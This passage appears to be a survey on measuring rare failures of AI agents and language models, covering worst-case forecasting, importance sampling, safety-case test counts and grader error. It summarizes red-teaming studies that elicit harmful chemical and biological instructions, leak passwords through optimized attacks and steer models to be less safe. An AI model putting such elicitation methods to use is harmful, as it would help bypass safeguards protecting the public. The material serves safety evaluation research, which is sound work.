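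This forecast is for the worst task and is little help in estimating the overall failure rate μ. On the same line, the riskiest thousandth of tasks adds only about 0.0035 percentage points to μ. The worst task matters most when someone can find and exploit it, or when a customer sends the same troublesome request every day.

If the evaluator has to measure p_i by counting failures, this method requires repeated trials of each task, and too few trials can produce an apparent tail of high-failure tasks where none exists. Suppose all 1,000 tasks fail 0.5% of the time and the evaluator runs each 100 times. The task with the most failures will typically fail four times, for an observed rate of 4%. Rerunning the ten tasks with the highest observed failure rates and using only the new results would expose the mistake.

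### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base models, they then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any one of 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so these large misses mostly involved tiny probabilities.

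For a safety claim, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The line through the ten highest scores gave too low a forecast 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a lognormal distribution fitted to the results for all the tested queries. Most of those queries are far from failing, so a curve that fits them well overall can still be inaccurate for the few most likely to fail.

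Most of these tests used the probability of one specific sentence. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 replies to each if too few queries had produced anything harmful. They included only substances for which none of 100 sampled queries drew harmful replies more than half the time, because those are the cases in which a developer would need a forecast. The average error in the worst-case forecast was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

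The test and deployment queries always came from the same generator, so these results don't cover cases where customers send kinds of requests that weren't in the test.

### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of task

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed why such forecasts go wrong. They split the error, meaning the forecast minus the actual highest score, into three main parts:

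- **Noise** comes from the chance positions of the highest scores in both samples. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from its scale. With ten points and the positions i/(M + 1), it makes forecasts slightly too high on average.
- **Curvature** matters when the tail is not a straight line. If scores rise faster than the line as tasks get rarer, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high.
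- **Missing kinds of task** make the forecast too low. If deployment contains a rare, risky kind of task that the test happened to lack, the line describes only the other kinds.

The third problem is severe in the running example. About 100 of 10,000 deployment tasks would be fragile, failing half the time, but a test of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of including no fragile tasks. If the other tasks never fail, every p_i in a test without fragile tasks is zero and the evaluator cannot fit a line. If the other tasks fail occasionally, say between once in 1,000 runs and once in 100,000, the evaluator can fit a line, but it describes only those occasional failures. More runs of the same 100 tasks would measure each p_i more precisely, but only new tasks could include fragile ones.

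A test can match deployment closely overall and still have this gap. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by common measures of difference while their one-in-n scores are arbitrarily far apart, for a large enough n. A risky kind of request that makes up two in every million barely changes the distribution, but it will probably produce the worst result in a million requests.

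They also tested the forecasts on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. The score was the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The eleven models came from two families and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the actual highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

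A test of 44 prompts is very small, and the direction of the error can change with a larger test. In a related measurement on one of the models, with deployments ten times as large as the test, forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. Forecasts for some other scores, such as the length of a reply, also tended to be too high, perhaps because those scores approach a maximum while the line keeps rising past it. An evaluator therefore can't correct the forecasts by adding a standard margin.

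### Training a model to be forecastable

If a model's behaviour on common tasks carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no method can forecast rare failures from common tasks alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment set from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. The model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so their main method blocks adjustments that would raise a task's risk score.

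In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimized attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training for forecastability reduced the forecast's squared error on new passwords about 60-fold. Training the model directly to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced it less than sixfold.

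Real prompts were harder to train on. After the first training runs on toxic user prompts, the models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. With a version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible, the models still replied normally, and the squared error fell by a factor of 3.2. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters.

The method also needs training tasks that include the rare kinds. It can straighten the tail for attacks or mistakes that the developer has already collected, but it gives no assurance about kinds that nobody thought of. A model trained to lower a particular score may also learn to fail in ways the score does not capture, so the researchers recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

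### Testing risky tasks more often

Reweighting starts from the definition of the overall failure rate, μ = Σ w_i p_i, where w_i is the share of deployment requests that task i makes up. Suppose the evaluator draws tasks from a different distribution, in which task i has probability q_i. Multiplying and dividing by q_i gives

μ = Σ q_i × (w_i/q_i) × p_i.

This is the average of (w_i/q_i)p_i over tasks drawn with the new probabilities. The evaluator can therefore draw n tasks from the new distribution, run each once, record y = 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and calculate

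estimate of μ = (1/n) Σ (w/q) y.

This is *importance sampling*. A task drawn 25 times as often as it occurs in deployment gets 1/25 of the weight, so the estimate is right on average. This only works if q_i is above zero for every task that occurs in deployment and can fail.

*Stratified sampling* applies the same idea to groups, as in the earlier test with extra clean-up tasks. If the evaluator tests n_h tasks from group h, which makes up a share W_h of deployment, and s_h of them fail, then

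estimate of μ = Σ W_h s_h/n_h.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses both formulas to estimate failure rates from deliberately unrepresentative samples of test cases. With one run per task, the variance of the stratified estimate is Σ W_h² μ_h(1 − μ_h)/n_h, where μ_h is the failure rate in group h. For a fixed total number of tasks, the variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to W_h√(μ_h(1 − μ_h)). This is *Neyman allocation*, which *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts to language models. The rule depends on failure rates that are unknown before the test, so evaluators have to approximate it.

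In the running example, 1% of tasks are fragile. Suppose that all of these involve linked folders, and that a simple program flags the 2% of requests whose files contain such folders. Half of the flagged requests are fragile, so flagged requests fail 25% of the time. The evaluator tests 500 flagged and 500 unflagged tasks, once each. A flagged task has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and an unflagged one has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. About 125 flagged tasks will fail, which gives

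(125 × 0.04 + 0 × 1.96)/1,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

The standard error is 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for 1,000 tasks drawn in the ordinary way. These 1,000 runs estimate μ as precisely as about 33,000 ordinary ones.

### Confidently wrong

Now suppose the agent has another weakness that the evaluator does not know about. In a further 0.5% of requests, two projects have similar names, and half the time the agent picks the wrong one. None of these requests involves linked folders. This raises the true failure rate to 0.75%.

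If the evaluator believes that only flagged requests can fail, Neyman allocation puts all 1,000 runs on them. The estimate will be about 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.45% to 0.55%. With 10,000 runs, the interval narrows to between 0.48% and 0.52%. Nothing in the results suggests a problem, but the true rate lies far outside both intervals because the second weakness has a q_i of zero in this test.

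Keeping half of the runs on unflagged tasks helps, but not reliably. About 0.26% of unflagged requests fail, so there is a 28% chance that none of the 500 unflagged runs fails. The estimate then stays near 0.5%, with a small standard error. A single unflagged failure adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, as much as 49 flagged failures.

As in the clean-up example, an upper bound on μ must also allow for failures in the group where none were observed. The unflagged group, with no failures in 500 tasks, adds about 0.59 percentage points to the bound, and testing more flagged tasks cannot reduce this amount.

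Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this kind of error can stay hidden from the usual checks. In their example, failure occurs when a normally distributed quantity is either very high or very low, but the tester has shifted the sampling towards high values only. For example, if failure means a value above 4 or below −3 standard deviations, and sampling is centred on 4, the true failure probability is 0.138%. The estimate will settle near 0.003%, about 44 times too low, while its measured error looks reasonable throughout. This happens because a sample has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of landing below −3, so in practice the tester never sees the more common kind of failure.

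They warn that automatic methods of finding failure-prone regions carry the same risk, since a search can find one region and miss another. They propose learning a region that is deliberately too large and reporting an upper bound, an approach they tested on a driving algorithm. But this region is guaranteed to contain every failure only if its geometry meets a certain condition, which would be hard to verify for requests written in ordinary language.

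### Learning where failures are

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found that failures on templated mathematics problems were concentrated at a few values, and it also shows how much reweighting can reduce the testing needed in such cases. Each of its nine templates had about 100,000 versions. In one about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of the model gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

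The researchers found such values with the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Draw versions of the problem with every value equally likely, and record which ones the model gets wrong.
2. Raise the probability of the values that appear in the failures, with weights that correct for how often the method drew them.
3. Draw new versions with the updated probabilities and repeat, for ten rounds in all.
4. Mix the result with the original distribution, which supplies 10% to 50% of the final draws, so that no value becomes impossible.

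In the best case, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, this method needed 156 times fewer test cases than uniform sampling to get an equally narrow interval. Most gains were far smaller, with a median of about 4.6 times fewer across the 17 combinations of model and problem with the largest number of votes and a 10% mix.

The votes matter because a failure here meant that the majority of several answers was wrong, with 16 answers in the best case. Voting moves a version's failure rate close to 0% if the model usually gets it right and close to 100% if it usually gets it wrong, so failures become more concentrated and easier to target. With four votes instead of 16, the gain in that best case almost disappeared. The researchers expect their method to work less well for an agent that acts on its first answer, since no vote corrects its occasional errors.

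They also reported only settings in which the 99% intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. Checking this required a reference value from a billion resampled results, which an evaluator on a limited budget would not have.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Work on very rare outputs of language models began with Wu and Hilton (2024), *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's most likely next one, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The models were small enough for the researchers to find the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few to expect even one input that produced the chosen token.

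Importance sampling was the more accurate of two approaches. It used the model's gradients to search for inputs that favoured the chosen token. The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, needs no example of the rare event. One version splits the model's internal state on each input into two parts, assumes that the parts vary independently, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails whenever the search finds no input that triggers the event.

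Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling frequently returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events.

Their own method uses *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If each of six stages has a 10% chance of leading to the next, the whole chain has a one-in-a-million chance, and an evaluator can estimate each 10% from a modest sample. At every stage, the method keeps the internal states that came closest to producing the token, copies them and varies the copies.

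The best method depended on how errors were weighted. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, splitting beat recombination on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination won because it tended to overestimate. Someone making a safety claim has reason to prefer that bias, and the worst error for them is an estimate of zero when the true rate is higher. All of these results concern single tokens in models with at most four layers, a much simpler setting than an agent that deletes files.

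### Rare replies to a single prompt

Reweighting can also reduce the number of replies needed to measure p_i for one task. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled its replies to a harmful request, and weighted each harmful reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

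The altered model must be able to fail in all the ways the original can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the danger "under-coverage": if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of harmful reply that matter in the original, those replies get enormous weights when they do appear, and the estimate becomes unstable. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample only from the original model and periodically shift the sampling budget towards partly written replies that seem to be leading to a failure.

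Knowing p_i precisely for one prompt still doesn't help much in predicting it for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

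They also used the results for 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst case among the remaining 70%, with good accuracy. But they split the rewordings at random, so the first group contained other wordings of nearly every request in the second. The test shows that the forecast can work for new wordings of known requests. A harder test would hold out whole requests or whole subjects.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

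A related problem is to predict how many prompts on a fixed list will produce a harmful reply at least once if each is tried, say, 1,000 times. Kazdan and colleagues made such predictions from at most 10,000 attempts in total, spread over 100 to 200 prompts or problems, and compared them with the results of trying each prompt or problem 10,000 times. Their fitted beta-binomial model came closest. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

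They also changed how the attempts were divided. Each new attempt goes to the prompt with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the prompt with the fewest attempts. In a safety test a success is a harmful reply, so the rule concentrates on prompts that have not yet produced one. They did this because predictions for many attempts depend almost entirely on the prompts with very low success probabilities. A prompt that works 25% of the time and one that works 75% of the time will both almost certainly have worked at least once after 1,000 attempts.

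For a simple estimator, they prove that the best number of attempts on a prompt with success probability p is proportional to

√(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)),

where k is the number of attempts to predict. This is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.05% for 1,000 attempts. It shrinks again for still smaller probabilities, so a prompt that can never succeed deserves no attempts. The practical rule can't recognize such prompts and keeps spending attempts on them. On artificial data with one very hard problem among many easy ones, the rule gave much better predictions than an equal division. The researchers found it difficult to isolate its benefit on real data.

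Broadwater and Broadwater address a similar question about how to choose prompts for deeper testing after a shallow test has found no failures. In both cases, the aim is to find or predict failures on existing prompts, and the raw results are a poor estimate of μ.

In the running example of 1,000 tasks and 10,000 runs, an evaluator following Kazdan and colleagues' rule would stop running each of the ten or so fragile tasks after its first failure, usually within two or three runs, and divide the rest of the budget among the tasks that never fail. The test would find almost every fragile task on the list but record only about ten failures in 10,000 runs, or 0.1%, a fifth of the true rate. Averaging each task's observed failure rate would give about 0.7%, which is too high because the runs of each fragile task end just after a failure. As in the two-stage test, the evaluator can avoid both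 errors by using only each task's first run to estimate μ.

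## How many distinct tasks a safety case needs

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the support agent, that use might be the next million customer requests. The company has to turn its target for those requests into a maximum failure rate and show by testing that the agent stays within it.

### From a deployment target to a failure rate

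Suppose the company wants at most a 5% chance that the agent deletes even one wrong file in a million requests. If the requests are independent draws from the deployment distribution, the chance of no failure in N requests is (1 − μ)^N, which is close to exp(−Nμ) when μ is small. Setting this to 0.95 gives

μ = −ln(0.95)/1,000,000 = 5.1 × 10⁻⁸,

or one failure in about 19.5 million requests. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 58 million independent tasks without a failure to show this with 95% confidence.

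The ratio of failure-free test tasks to requests in the target is ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or about 58.4, for any number of requests. If Design B ran its 10,000 tasks without a failure, it would meet this standard for only 171 requests.

The number of tasks is this large partly because the safety case demands 95% twice, once for the chance of a clean deployment and once for confidence in the limit. A Bayesian evaluator with a uniform prior can instead calculate the chance of a clean deployment directly. After n clean tasks, the chance that the next N requests all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). This reaches 95% when n is about 19N, or 19 million tasks for a million requests. Even a 50% chance of a million clean requests requires a million clean tasks.

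Less demanding targets need far fewer:

| Target for the next million requests | Highest acceptable μ | Clean tasks needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance of any failure | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 58 million |
| At most a 50% chance of any failure | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.3 million |
| At most 10 failures on average | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| At most 1,000 failures on average | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |

These limits are still safe to use if customers often repeat requests, because repetition makes a clean record more likely.

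### Tables of required tasks

The number of distinct tasks a safety case needs depends on the claimed upper limit on the failure rate, the confidence level and the number of failures in the test. At 95% confidence, a test with no failures needs about 3.0 divided by the limit. The 3.0 rises to 4.7 with one failure, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three. Each of these constants is the expected number of failures at which there is a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer in the test.

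| Claimed limit on μ | 95%, no failures | 95%, 1 failure | 95%, 2 failures | 95%, 3 failures | 99%, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 470 | 630 | 780 | 460 |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 7,800 | 4,600 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 78,000 | 46,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 | 780,000 | 460,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 7.8 million | 4.6 million |
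| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million | 78 million | 46 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 470 million | 630 million | 780 million | 460 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion | 7.8 billion | 4.6 billion |

The counts are for independent tasks from the deployment distribution, not for runs or for prompts that share templates.

If each task costs $100 to prepare and $1 to run, 3,000 tasks for the support agent would cost about $300,000. The 58 million tasks needed to show that a million requests would probably produce no failures would cost $5.9 billion.

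### Good systems that fail the test

A test with the minimum number of tasks is hard to pass, even for an agent whose true failure rate is well below the limit. Suppose the claimed limit is one failure in 1,000 tasks and the agent's true rate is one in 10,000. In 3,000 tasks, the expected number of failures is 0.3, so the agent has a 1 − exp(−0.3) = 26% chance of failing at least once. To have a 95% chance of no failures, an agent needs a failure rate 1/58 of the limit.

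A larger test that tolerates some failures treats good systems more fairly:

| Failures allowed | Tasks for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Chance that an agent twice as good fails the test | Chance that an agent ten times as good fails the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 69% | 8% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 61% | 3% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 54% | 1% |

An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any one of the four tests. The evaluator has to choose one test in advance, because switching later gives the agent a second chance to pass. Planning for 3,000 tasks with no failures, but extending the test to 4,700 if one failure occurs, raises that agent's overall chance of passing to 7.6%.

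### What software reliability engineers concluded

Engineers working on aircraft and nuclear plants encountered these numbers decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for one failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take about three times as long, even if nothing failed.

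They also examined a shortcut, in which developers repair each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six programs, they fitted a trend to the failure rate as programmers removed successive faults. For one program, the trend reached the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years of testing.

Butler and Finelli's calculation has an exception for slow systems. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its chance of failing on any one input must be extremely small. If a system handled only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough to meet the same 10⁻⁹ requirement. They doubted that this would often help, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone must also check that each answer is right.

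An AI agent partly fits the exception. Customers send requests far less often than sensors do, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Computing time is therefore a smaller obstacle than finding millions of realistic, distinct tasks and grading them correctly.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they explain that they had examined testing, extrapolation from repairs, redundant designs and good engineering practice. Combining these supported stronger claims than any one alone, but the result often fell several orders of magnitude short of what some applications required. Other writers had credited them with claiming a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini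 reject this, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

### The safety levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, sets four *safety integrity levels*, abbreviated SIL. Each sets a maximum failure probability, per demand for functions that act only when needed and per hour for functions that run continuously. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate how much failure-free operation would support each level at 95% confidence:

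| Level | Limit per demand | Demands without failure | Limit per hour | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

At 99% confidence, the requirements are about 50% higher. By this arithmetic, Design B with no failures would support the per-demand limit for SIL 3. Design A would not support even SIL 1, despite its 10,000 runs, because it has only 20 tasks.

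The hours in the table are easy to misuse because a long log may hold few observations. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 application and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure, three times the number in the table. An operating system carries information forward from one moment to the next, so a single observation runs from start-up to shut-down and includes every input in between. The client may have far fewer observations than one would expect from the hours logged, and future sessions will almost certainly contain sequences of inputs that never occurred before.

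An agent that remembers earlier conversations raises the same difficulty. If the support agent keeps notes between requests, one misleading note could cause a hundred wrong deletions. The evaluator then has to either reset the agent before each task, which tests a different system from the one customers use, or count a whole history of requests as one observation.

For software, the standard recommends development methods for each level instead of requiring developers to demonstrate these failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of the standard still did not agree on what failure rate those methods achieve.

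### Dividing the requirement between safeguards

A company can reduce the number of tasks its safety case needs by relying on other safeguards as well as the agent. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a precedent at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The reactor's software protection system was originally allowed to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler hardware system. Later testing under realistic conditions supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

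For the support agent, the company could keep deleted files for 30 days. Suppose staff can restore all but one in 100 wrongly deleted files. The chance of any permanent loss in a million requests then stays below 5% if the agent's own failure rate is at most 5.1 × 10⁻⁶. This reduces the required number of clean tasks from 58 million to about 580,000. The company would also need about 300 successful restorations to support the one-in-100 figure.

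But the restorations have to undo the kind of damage the agent's real mistakes would cause, and those mistakes are too rare to collect. If the agent sometimes follows a linked folder into the backup and deletes both the original files and the copies there, 300 ordinary restorations would never reveal it.

Butler and Finelli object to assuming independent failures in systems where several separately written programs vote on each output. Suppose each of three programs fails once in a million executions. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. Without that assumption, the evaluator has to measure joint failures directly, which takes as much testing as verifying the original claim. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence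 would predict.

A short test can't show whether programs fail independently. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way to make the remaining assumption visible. One part of the system does the complex work, and a much simpler part can bring the system to a safe state. The simple part may be small enough for a proof that it has no faults at all. If P_A is the probability that the complex part fails, P_B the probability that the simple part is imperfect, and C the probability that something defeats both together, then

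probability of failure ≈ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

With P_A and P_B both at 10⁻³ and C at 10⁻⁵, the result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The common cause, C, accounts for about 91% of that, so more tests of the complex part would hardly change the result. For the support agent, the simple part might be a short program that blocks any deletion outside the folder the customer named.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

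An evaluator may have reasons other than test results to trust an agent, such as the record of similar agents or, if the agent is a short program, a proof about its behavior. A Bayesian analysis can include these reasons in the prior, but few people can defend a complete prior distribution.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the evaluator needs to state only one or two beliefs that the evidence can justify. The evaluator then considers every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion after the test.

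Suppose the evaluator is 90% confident, before testing, that the agent fails at most once in 10,000 requests. The company needs 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000. If the test produces no failures, the worst prior has just two points:

- a 90% chance that μ is exactly one in 10,000, because any lower rate would make the clean record more likely and increase confidence;
- a 10% chance that μ is just above one in 1,000, because a clean record would count more strongly against any higher rate.

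After n clean tasks, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = 0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n).

This reaches 95% after about 830 tasks, compared with 3,000 by the rule of three. The number depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Initial confidence that μ is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence that μ is at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,700 |
| 50% | 3,300 |
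| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An evaluator who starts with weak confidence needs more tasks than the rule of three requires, while one who is already 95% confident needs no test. No number of tasks completed without failure can support a limit below one in 10,000, because the stated belief allows the entire 90% probability to be at exactly that failure rate.

Repeated trials can prevent a clean record from raising the evaluator's confidence. If the evaluator knows nothing about how failures vary between tasks, the worst case is that a good agent's failures are spread evenly over all tasks while a bad agent always fails on a few. With ten trials per task, an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 0.9999^(10n) chance of a clean record on n tasks, while an agent that always fails on one task in 1,000 has a 0.999^n chance. These chances are almost equal, so a clean record doesn't help distinguish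 the two agents, and confidence stays at 90% however many tasks the evaluator adds. Using only the first run of each task avoids the problem.

Bishop and colleagues apply the method to a different quantity, the probability that the next demand fails. Their expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0005. Before any testing, the worst case is that the remaining 1% of the probability falls on a system that always fails, so the probability of failure is 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01, or about 1%. After 50 clean demands, the worst-case probability is below 0.06%, because a system that nearly always fails could not have produced that record.

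The worst-case prior depends on the question. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that reusing a prior chosen for a different question can make a supposedly cautious conclusion too optimistic.

### Miles for self-driving cars

Zhao and colleagues compared the method with a widely cited estimate for self-driving cars from the US research institute RAND. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same calculation as the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate to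 within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Zhao and colleagues supposed that engineers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

The advantage disappears when deaths occur. For a limit 20% below the human rate, with 43 deaths, the classical calculation needs about 5 billion miles and the conservative Bayesian one needs 79 billion, even with 90% initial confidence. The worst prior now puts that 90% at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, one death in 10¹⁵ miles. At that rate 43 deaths are almost impossible, so the record suggests that the car belongs to the other 10%. Reversing that inference takes a very large number of further miles.

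### Where the prior belief comes from

Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the testing needed only if the evaluator starts with strong confidence, so the safety case has to justify that confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts the method on this condition, noting that relatively high initial confidence could reduce vehicle testing to a feasible amount.

Bishop and colleagues, who developed the method, acknowledge that the belief is hard to obtain. They note that experts struggle to give even one or two points on a prior distribution and are very poor at judging extreme probabilities. They think experts are more comfortable saying that a very simple program might contain no faults than that a complex program has faults but almost never fails. A language model is a complex program, so experts would have to make the less comfortable claim.

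Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on history. An assessor would look at similar systems that passed similar checks, find what share later proved free of safety faults in extensive use, and reduce that share to allow for weaknesses in the data. But Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that engineers were not collecting such records, even of how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. To justify 90% confidence in the support agent, an evaluator would need the failure rates in use of earlier agents that developers judged equally safe on similar evidence. That confidence must also rest on evidence other than the new test, or the evaluator counts the same successes twice.

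### When the grader makes mistakes

All of these numbers assume that the evaluator recognises every failure and never mistakes a success for one. If the grader detects a share d of real failures and raises a false alarm on a share f of successes, the measured failure rate is

dμ + f(1 − μ).

Suppose the true failure rate is one in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags one success in 1,000. In a million tasks, it will flag about 10 real failures and 1,000 successes. The measured rate is then 0.101%, about a hundred times the true rate.

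The estimate remains unreliable even after subtracting the expected number of false alarms. Even if the evaluator knew the false-alarm rate exactly, the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 32 in either direction by chance, more than three times the number of real failures. The evaluator would need about 40 million tasks for the expected number of real failures to be twice the standard error.

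Human review handles false alarms much better. Someone has to check only the flagged runs, about 1,010 out of a million. An evaluator who wants to claim a clean record with an automatic grader therefore has to plan for this review from the start.

Missed failures are harder to handle because they leave no flag to check. If the grader detects only 80% of failures, the upper bound after a clean record rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n). The evaluator can estimate the detection rate by planting known failures among the graded runs. If the grader catches all 200 planted wrong deletions, it misses at most 1.5% of such cases, with 95% confidence. But planted failures cover only the kinds somebody thought of. Checking a random sample of passed runs would cover the others, but showing that fewer than one pass in 100,000 hides a failure would take 300,000 human reviews.

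One fault can also mask another, and Ladkin and Littlewood require evaluators to find the masked failures. For example, if a network error stops the support agent before it reaches the deletion step, the grader may record that the agent deleted no wrong files, although the run gives no evidence about how the agent behaves at that step.

Evaluators also need to record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether a self-driving car should brake or continue. The software can intervene needlessly or miss a danger, but a log may record only that it made a mistake. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Evaluators of a support agent should likewise count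 wrongful refusals to delete a file separately from wrongful deletions.

Littlewood and Strigini expected this kind of doubt to matter more over time. Faster computers make very long simulated tests possible, but the strength of the claim then depends on how trustworthy the simulation and grading are.

### Updates restart the count

A failure-free test record applies only to the version of the software that was tested. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* stresses that the software must not change at all during the test, because a small change in a program can abruptly change its behaviour.

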